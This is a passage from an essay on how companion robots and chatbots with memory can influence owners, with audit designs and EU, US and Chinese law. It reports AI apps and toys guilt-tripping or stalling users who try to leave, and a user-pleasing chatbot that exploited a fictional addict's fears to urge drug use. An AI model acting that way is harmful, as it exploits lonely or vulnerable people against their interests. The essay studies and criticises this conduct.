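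Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 people in the UK talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Only some had a version that could draw on their earlier chats. The researchers also varied how much the chatbot encouraged a relationship. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which let them turn its warmth, humour and claims of personal feeling up or down by degrees.

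Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the trial, it made people more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. The chatbot's warmth had much broader effects. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale and their sense of being understood by about 10. They also made people slightly more comfortable sharing personal information. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth.

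The topic of conversation also mattered. In the first week, participants who discussed emotional and personal topics were about 4 points more comfortable disclosing things than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week they were about 9 points more comfortable. A companion robot spends much of its time on personal topics, so its owner may confide in it more and more whether or not it remembers anything.

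Designers can't end a robot's influence over people by removing its memory, since a warm manner and daily contact can create attachment without it. Makers also can't justify a large memory by saying that it makes people feel close to the robot, because memory was one of the less important causes of that feeling in these two trials.

### Making it hard to leave

Companies that earn money from time spent with a companion have a reason to delay goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a test in which software chatted with six popular companion apps and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some ignored the goodbye and others hinted at a secret. PolyBuzz used manipulation 59% of the time and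 Chai 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, never did, so the behaviour is evidently a design choice.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell message. It answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines modelled on the apps. People who got the polite goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for about 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.60 and stayed for about 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity, and some people replied to the more aggressive lines out of anger. Enjoyment explained none of the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the people in them had repeated that they wanted to leave.

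The experiment probably exaggerates how easily people can be persuaded to stay, because the instructions told them when to say goodbye and they may have had nowhere else to be. In another experiment, people who read a needy or coercive reply were more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. People who read the "one more thing" line, the tactic that kept users longest, were no more likely to say this than people who read a neutral goodbye.

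None of this required any memory. Each user was new to the app and exchanged four pairs of messages with it before the goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues also found that the line worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. Memory could still make it stronger. The chatbot's "one more thing" was an empty promise, whereas a robot could say that it had been wondering about the results of its owner's scan. Few people would walk out of the room after hearing that, though these experiments did not test a line of this kind.

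Memory can also discourage people from giving up a robot permanently, even if the robot never says anything manipulative. After two years, a robot has stored its owner's stories, his medication and the names of his grandchildren, none of which a competitor's robot would have. People stay with the same doctor or hairdresser for similar reasons, and nothing about this is covert. This reluctance to leave becomes leverage when the company uses it, for instance by raising the subscription price and warning the owner that the memories will disappear if he cancels.

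There is plenty of anecdotal evidence of such attachment. De Freitas and colleagues mention Replika users who reacted with something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app, and the children who lost Moxie were distressed too. But these people lost a character, a voice and a daily habit along with whatever the system remembered. To isolate the effect of the memory, a researcher could offer owners an identical new robot, with the old robot's memory copied over for half of them, and compare how much money the two groups would want in order to switch. The difference would measure how much owners value the memory itself.

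Ireri describes the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, "stockpiled intimate personal details" about him, and that the resulting psychological profile kept him engaged. Ireri accepts that it is difficult to causally link a memory feature to a death, but argues that companies should take precautions without waiting for proof.

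### What a robot's body adds

A robot might be more persuasive than a chatbot because it is in the room. Deng and others' review of 65 studies, cited by Andriella and colleagues, found that physical presence can improve people's opinion of a robot and their performance on a task, particularly when the robot acts as their superior or subordinate. Neither effect is the same as persuasion, but the patients who followed a robot's instructions more readily than a tablet's are close to an example of it.

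Two results from the conflicting trust experiments are relevant to long-term influence. In the comparison with an on-screen twin, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In the comparison with a smart speaker, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after mistakes. If that is typical, owners may forgive a robot for mistakes that would make them return a speaker, and they might also forgive a clumsy sales pitch.

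A 2018 experiment by Aroyo and colleagues is closer to outright exploitation, because the robot got some people to reveal personal information and to gamble. Measuring how much the robot's body contributed would require a second group that received the same requests from a screen.

Leyzberg and colleagues came closest to combining personal knowledge with a body. According to Andriella and colleagues, they found that people learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a physical robot than when it was a character on a screen or only a voice. Learning more is a kind of influence, and a beneficial one. But a tutor and its pupil usually have the same goal, so the result can't show what happens when a robot's maker wants something that its owner doesn't.

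None of the experiments described here varied memory, embodiment and persuasion together. The large experiments on persuasion and memory used text on a screen, and those with physical robots mostly measured liking, trust or learning. Any claim about how strongly a robot with a long memory can influence its owner therefore combines results from different kinds of study, and depends on the effects adding up or multiplying, which they might not do.

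### Strong leverage or exaggerated fear

Some scholars think the danger is already clear from how these companies make money. Andriella and colleagues describe work by Axelsson and Seeck, who analyse social robots by combining two ideas. The first is surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model in which companies collect data on people's behaviour to predict it and, increasingly, to shape it. The second is governmentality, Michel Foucault's account of power that works through norms people adopt for themselves, with little need for force. On this view, a friendly robot in the home is well suited to both collecting data and using it.

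Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) make a similar argument about chatbots in more detail in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*. A company that sells predictions earns more when they are more accurate, so it wants more data. When a product acts human, people treat it as a relationship, so they use it more and tell it more. They may also be less willing to see it regulated, because they feel they are dealing with a friend instead of a company.

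Coggins (2025) argues in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)* that people become friends partly by telling each other true things about their lives. A robot has had no life to talk about, so only the person discloses anything, and Coggins notes that robots almost always pass on what they hear to their manufacturers. A robot that successfully imitates a friend could therefore lead a person to reveal things they meant only for someone who cares about them.

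These arguments rest on real incentives, and De Freitas and colleagues found five apps acting on them. But the arguments also assume that memory is an effective tool for influencing people, and experiments give much less support for that. Personal data added less than half a percentage point to political persuasion. Memory did not make people feel closer to a chatbot over five days or like it more over four weeks. Eight weeks of covert arguments had less effect than one open conversation. Someone who read only these trials would conclude that the evidence does not justify the level of fear.

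People who think memory gives robots strong influence can fairly object that the trials were short and that most participants were healthy adults. Researchers overseen by ethics boards also had no reason to find out what most influences a lonely person. A company with many robots can test thousands of variations on its customers and keep the ones that increase sales.

The other weakness of the trials is that they report averages. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everybody moved by 0.43 points, or that 1 person in 100 moved by 43 points and the rest didn't move at all. The results contain no evidence of the second pattern, but an average can't rule it out, and it is the kind of harm that people fear from companion robots. A company could also use a robot's memory to find that one person. A dishonest seller can make a lot of money from a few people who can't say no, without having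 to persuade large numbers as a political campaign does.

The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on tailoring, at least for political opinions. But emotional appeals when someone says goodbye clearly work on many people even without memory, and knowing a person's worries is unlikely to make them weaker. The effect of a robot choosing its owner's worst moments to persuade them is unknown. A regulator that waits for a large average effect before acting might allow considerable harm to a small number of people. Companies would be wrong to conclude that memory is harmless because a trial found little effect on voters.

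A direct test would need four groups: a robot with memory, the same robot without it, and a screen version of each, all trying to sell the same thing over several months. The interesting quantity is how much more difference memory makes in the robot than on the screen. Suppose that this extra effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effects that chatbot trials have found. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of significance, each group would need

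4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 784 people,

or more than 3,100 in total, half of them with a robot at home. Experiments with physical robots are usually far smaller. With 20 people in each of two groups, as in the Japanese lesson where a robot criticised its students, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. They would probably miss an effect of the size that matters here. Few universities can put 1,500 robots into people's homes for several months. The companies that sell them already have, and they could run the experiment with customers who agree to take part.

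## Testing for manipulation and setting limits on it

An outside auditor cannot put 1,500 robots into people's homes, but a few testers can record what a robot says and when it says it, which provides much of the evidence of manipulation. Testers will find little official guidance. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Owns the Robot?* that commercial audits exist for AI without a body but are still limited for robots. The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, does not appear to cover psychological or emotional safety.

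### Running the same situations with memory on and off

Like the deletion test, the basic audit uses two robots of the same model and an invented owner, such as a 74-year-old man whose wife died in the spring and who finds Sunday evenings hard. For two weeks, a tester plays this man and tells both robots the same things. The auditor then turns off one robot's memory and takes both robots through the same scenes, such as a morning chat, a conversation about his wife, a request for advice on hearing aids, a Sunday evening and a goodbye.

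Turning the memory off has to stop every system from using it. A robot might stop mentioning the man's wife while a server still used his profile to decide when to offer him a subscription. The auditor should therefore ask the maker for a record of which data each system read.

Language models give different replies to the same words, so the auditor has to run each scene many times. Both robots have to be restored to a saved state before each run, or the one with memory will still have a record of the previous run.

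Finding out whether the robot's behavior influences owners requires a trial with real owners, because testers can only show what the robot does. The maker would randomly give consenting owners a version with or without memory and compare four outcomes.

| Outcome | What to count | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Offers accepted, and how many buyers cancel within a month | Memory made the offer more suitable |
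| Time spent | Minutes a day, and minutes after the owner first tries to leave | The owner enjoys the conversations |
| Disclosures | Personal facts per session, noting whether the robot asked | The robot follows the conversation better |
| Goodbyes | How often the robot does anything except say goodbye | It had an urgent reminder to give |

Axelsson and colleagues cite a study in which people told a robot more about their personal lives when they felt stressed, lonely or low, and warn that someone could exploit this tendency. The auditor should check whether the robot asks more personal questions when users feel this way.

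If the robot sells more subscriptions with memory on, that does not prove manipulation, but testing two more versions would make the result easier to interpret. One remembers only harmless facts, such as the owner's name and favourite tea. If it sells as many subscriptions as the robot with the full record, owners are probably responding to being remembered. The other has the full record but gives its reason aloud: "I'm mentioning the subscription now because you told me that Sundays are hard." If far fewer owners then accept the offer, its success probably depended on owners not knowing why the robot had chosen that moment. The drop would be evidence of hidden influence but not proof, since some owners may refuse only because the sentence is awkward.

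### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20% of owners accept a subscription offer from a robot without memory, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090 people,

or about 2,200 in total. The auditor has to count people, not offers, because ten offers to the same man tell us much less than one offer to each of ten men.

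Most studies of physical robots are much smaller. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a study in which University of Washington researchers watched eight children play with Curio toys, which remember their conversations. One researcher warned that such toys "could manipulate the kids into attachment". A study of eight children can reveal such a problem but can't measure how common it is.

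A five-point rise is still worth a lot to a company. In a fleet the size of Eiliko's, 68,000 robots, it would mean 3,400 extra subscriptions. A maker can detect such a rise in its ordinary sales data, but an outsider usually can't, so a regulator or large buyer should require the maker to run the comparison and hand over the results.

Letting each owner use both versions in turn reduces the number of people needed. This works reasonably well for measuring time spent, but if someone buys a subscription in the first month, researchers can't tell whether they would have bought one in the second. What owners tell the robot in the first month may also affect how they treat it in the second.

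### Checks that need fewer people

Reading logs needs no trial at all. The auditor takes a random sample of sales offers and goodbyes and flags any that mention a death, an illness, loneliness or money worries. If 5% of a robot's offers contain such an appeal, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The log must show which memories the software retrieved as well as what the robot said, because the robot can use a widower's grief to time an offer without mentioning his wife. Timing is easy to check. For an owner who is awake 112 hours a week, the four hours of Sunday evening are less than 4% of his waking time. If the robot makes 20% of its offers to him in those hours, the maker should explain why.

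Reading real owners' logs invades their privacy. The auditor can test the robot with invented owners, ask real ones for permission, or have software count how often the robot retrieved memories labelled as sensitive before it made an offer.

The auditor should repeat these checks after every change of model, because a model can learn to exploit people without anyone planning it. *SB 867* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a test by Williams and others, who study what happens when developers train models to please users. Their chatbot told a fictional taxi driver who was trying to give up methamphetamine that he needed "a small hit" to keep his job. It used what it knew about his work and fears to persuade him. An auditor who tested only cheerful, healthy personas would miss this behavior.

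### What the US PIRG toy tests show about outside testing

US PIRG Education Fund has shown that a small team can learn a lot by buying products and talking to them. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group tested four AI toys. According to the extract in FlowingData (2025), two of the toys "at times discouraged us from leaving" when testers said they had to go.

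Retesting a year later showed which companies had fixed their toys. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after its bear, Kumma, talked at length about sex in 2025. Daily Voice reports that in 2026 Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo had promised a rigorous review, but its bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row.

Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Walmart and Macy's, like Amazon, withdrew toys that the 2026 report had flagged. More than 155 child safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent testing shows they are safe.

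The same method would work for memory. A tester could say "I have to go now" to a toy on the first day, and again after two weeks of telling it about a lonely time at school. If the toy says goodbye on the first day but brings up the loneliness on the fifteenth, its memory has made leaving harder. This test would show what a toy can do, but not how often it does so in children's homes or how children react.

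### Three hard cases

Defining manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness doesn't settle every case, particularly when the robot is trying to help.

Suppose the father with the care companion refuses his blood pressure tablet. He once told the robot that he wants to be fit enough to take his grandson Leo fishing in June. The robot could say, "You wanted to go fishing with Leo in June, and the tablets are part of that." This helps him by giving him a true reason based on his own goal. He can weigh that reason and reply that the tablets make him dizzy. If the robot says, "Leo will be so sad if you don't take it", it invents a child's feelings to shame him. He may not see this as a tactic. Andriella and colleagues suggest that people may take a robot's personalised behaviour as a sign of care, which could make them easier to influence. Even the first appeal can become pressure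 if the robot repeats it after he has said no.

Suppose the robot has learned that he is low on Sunday evenings. Reminding him then to ring his sister helps him, because that is when he most needs company. But the software might also learn that he agrees to his physiotherapy exercises most readily when he is low, because he hasn't the energy to argue. Prompting him then because he is least able to refuse would be manipulation, even though the exercises are good for him and the robot says nothing false. If he most needs a reminder on the same evening that he is least able to refuse it, he can choose the time himself on a day when he feels well.

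In the last case, the widower talks to his robot about his wife for half an hour on the anniversary of her death. The robot then tells him that premium subscribers can talk for longer. If what he said triggered the offer and he doesn't know that, the offer is manipulative, even though the robot states the price plainly and longer conversations might comfort him. He thought he was confiding in a listener, but the company treated what he said as a sales opportunity. The company could send the same offer in a monthly email and lose little.

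Designers of health and care robots have a strong argument against banning emotional appeals, because persuading people is part of what these robots are for. A patient who skips tablets may have a stroke, a plain reminder is easy to ignore, and good nurses appeal to patients' feelings every day by mentioning their grandchildren. A ban might protect makers from criticism but leave some patients sicker. Axelsson and colleagues also cite some evidence that robots do people good, an experiment in which a wellbeing exercise improved people's mood when done with a robot but not with a voice assistant. One participant in their own study expected people to be disappointed if they had to explain again who they were to a robot that had supported them.

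This reply justifies appeals to goals that patients have chosen for themselves. The comparison with nurses is less convincing, because a nurse can see when an appeal upsets someone, answers to a professional body, and earns nothing if the patient buys a subscription. A designer can provide some of the same protection by having the robot ask in advance, "When you don't feel like taking your tablets, may I remind you about Leo?" A clinician can approve the wording, and with the patient's knowledge, the robot can report repeated refusals to the care team instead of pressing harder. If dementia prevents the patient from answering, people who know him well can say what he would have accepted.

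### European law on manipulation

The EU AI Act covers AI in robots as well as on phones. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small companies).

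Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A widower who pays €10 a month for a subscription he didn't want has probably not suffered significant harm, although one who spent his savings might have. The list of vulnerabilities also leaves out loneliness, so a lonely man of 45 probably wouldn't qualify, though an 80-year-old might because of his age. The Act's recitals exclude common and lawful advertising practices, as well as medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards. The medical exclusion allows care robots to make the appeal to the fishing trip in some cases.

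The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. It bans this in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore can't use a robot that photographs pupils whenever they look upset. In a care home, the ban applies to a robot reading staff's emotions, but not residents'. A system like Kim's, which scores emotion from words alone, probably falls outside the definition, even though its record may be just as revealing.

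Emotion recognition that the Act permits, for instance in a private home, generally counts as high-risk. Its maker will have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to emotion recognition.

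Consumer law is more useful to the widower. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive regulates how businesses treat consumers, whatever technology they use, so it covers sales by a robot. It doesn't require significant harm, only that an unfair practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. If the practice targets a vulnerable group, courts consider its likely effect on an average member of that group. When judging whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware" and which is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

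Bereavement could well qualify. A company might argue that no employee knew about the death and that only its software had a record of it. That defence would be weak if the company had advertised the robot's ability to remember. The directive offers no protection in the case of the tablets, because the father isn't making a commercial decision.

### California and New York

California's existing law covers any "companion chatbot", which it defines as an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The full definition, given in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), does not require a screen. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce an emotional response. Memory can therefore help bring a robot under the law.

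The law does little to limit influence on adults. It does not prohibit selling to a grieving man, for example. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. Few people will mistake a desk robot for a human, so the disclosure rule will rarely apply to one. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

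Children get much more protection from Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companions must have "persistent conversational memory" off by default for under-18s, and only a parent can turn it on. The definition excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply their preferences. Some exceptions also apply to users aged 16 and over.

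Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship. They may not use personal information from conversations to target advertising at a child, but they may show advertisements based on interests the child expresses in the current session.

Enforcement will be weaker for robot makers than for large AI companies. The law requires independent audits from 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million, which probably include most makers of social robots, are exempt until 2032. A child who suffers only financial harm can't sue unless the harm exceeds $1,000. The law also removes California's earlier duties towards minors, including reminders every three hours to take a break. It seems to remove them on 1 January 2027, six months before the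 new duties begin.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that California's separate four-year ban on AI companion toys is too broad and denies children technology that might benefit them. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a toy whose memory a parent could turn off.

Since November 2025, New York has had a law on AI companions that covers users of all ages. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). A second law, which protects minors, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers AI systems that people use through writing or sound (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026), so a talking robot qualifies.

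The second law comes close to banning persistent memory for children. With minors, a companion may not use information about their health, wellbeing or personal matters that it acquired from them more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. It also may not make emotional appeals or imply that it has a personal relationship with them. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

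Unlike California's rule, the rule on memory has no exception for safety. If a seven-year-old tells a kitchen robot on Monday that nuts make her ill, the robot is apparently not allowed to use that information on Tuesday, though it could if her mother had provided it. The Business Council of New York State, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, called the bill's definition of a chatbot overly broad and the bill unworkable.

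Both states' laws also depend on being able to check each user individually. A grandmother may pass an age check when she sets up her robot, but it will also pick up her grandson's voice when he visits. To apply different rules to him, the robot has to detect that a child is speaking, which could lead makers to analyse every visitor's voice. Keeping personal memories off until the adult owner asks for them would protect him without this voice analysis.

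### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates emotional manipulation of adults directly. Its rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that imitate human personality and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not encourage emotional dependency or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Providers must end a session promptly when the user asks. They must also let users copy and delete their chat history, and give older users safety warnings and help.

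The rules apply to services in text, audio, video "or other formats". The law firm's summary doesn't mention robots, but UBTech's U1, which the company sells as a constant companion, fits the description. Learning and education services are exempt, so a robot tutor might not be covered. The rules probably don't cover a foreign company that serves Chinese users from abroad either.

Fines under the Chinese rules are low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service would cost a company far more. Just Security argues that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependency as a risk for people of every age. The Chinese rules also ban content that "violates socialist core values", so another country would have to adopt the protections against manipulation without the political censorship.

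| Law | Does it reach a physical robot? | What it offers a lonely adult |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act bans | Yes | Protection if significant harm is likely |
| EU consumer law | Yes, in its dealings with consumers | The best case against a sale that exploits grief |
| California's companion laws | Yes, if it can sustain a relationship | A suicide protocol, but no limit on selling |
| New York's companion laws | Yes, if it meets the definition of a companion | A suicide protocol and regular reminders |
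| China's rules | Probably | A ban on emotional manipulation and on obstructing exit |

### Limits a maker can build in

Outside China, these laws let a maker use much of the information a robot holds about an adult, subject to data protection law. A careful maker can set stricter limits, and a care provider can write them into a contract.

| Limit | How an auditor can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
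| No commercial use of memory | Confirm that the sales system can't read the record | The robot may miss an offer the owner would have wanted |
| No use of inferred vulnerability | Search offers and logs for inferences about mood or loneliness | A model can make the inference again during a conversation |
| Show which memory prompted a suggestion | Compare the stated reason with the retrieval log | The owner may not understand it or may ignore it |
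| Separate care from sales | Check that offers arrive by another channel and at fixed times | The maker still profits from time spent |
| Duty of loyalty | Ask whose interests a design decision served | Courts and companies may disagree about what it requires |

A ban on commercial use of memory is the easiest limit to verify, because the maker can keep the record where its sales software cannot access it. The ban would have prevented the offer on the anniversary. It needs one exception, for owners who ask for help with a purchase. If the widower wants help choosing a hearing aid, the robot should be able to use its record of his stiff fingers, provided its maker earns nothing from his choice.

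A ban on using inferences about a person's vulnerabilities has to allow for helpful uses. A care robot may need to infer that a man is unsteady on his feet so that it can warn him about the stairs. The ban should therefore cover using such inferences to sell him things, prolong conversations or overcome a refusal. Deleting the stored inferences isn't enough, because a language model can infer from a week of his conversations that he is lonely.

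Telling the user why the robot said something turns some hidden influence into open persuasion. The software should take the reason from its record of what it retrieved, because a language model asked to explain itself may make up a plausible answer. The robot should give the reason privately, like any other sensitive message. An explanation gives little protection to someone with dementia, so the other limits matter more.

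Separating care from sales prevents a medication reminder from becoming an advertisement, but a maker that sells nothing else may still benefit if its robot delays users who try to end a conversation. A care provider can remove part of that incentive by paying the maker a flat fee, with no bonus for use.

The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a broader remedy, a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to use people's data and trust against their interests. This duty would cover tactics that a list of banned features fails to anticipate. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related proposal to treat online companies as fiduciaries, arguing that such a duty would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. That conflict is strongest for companies that earn their money from advertising, and weaker for a robot maker whose customers pay for the product.

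The maker of a household robot should owe its duty of loyalty to the person whose memories the robot uses, even when someone else pays for the robot. For example, a daughter may pay for her father's robot and want him to take every tablet, while he may want to skip the one that makes him dizzy. A duty owed to the paying customer would put her wishes ahead of his.
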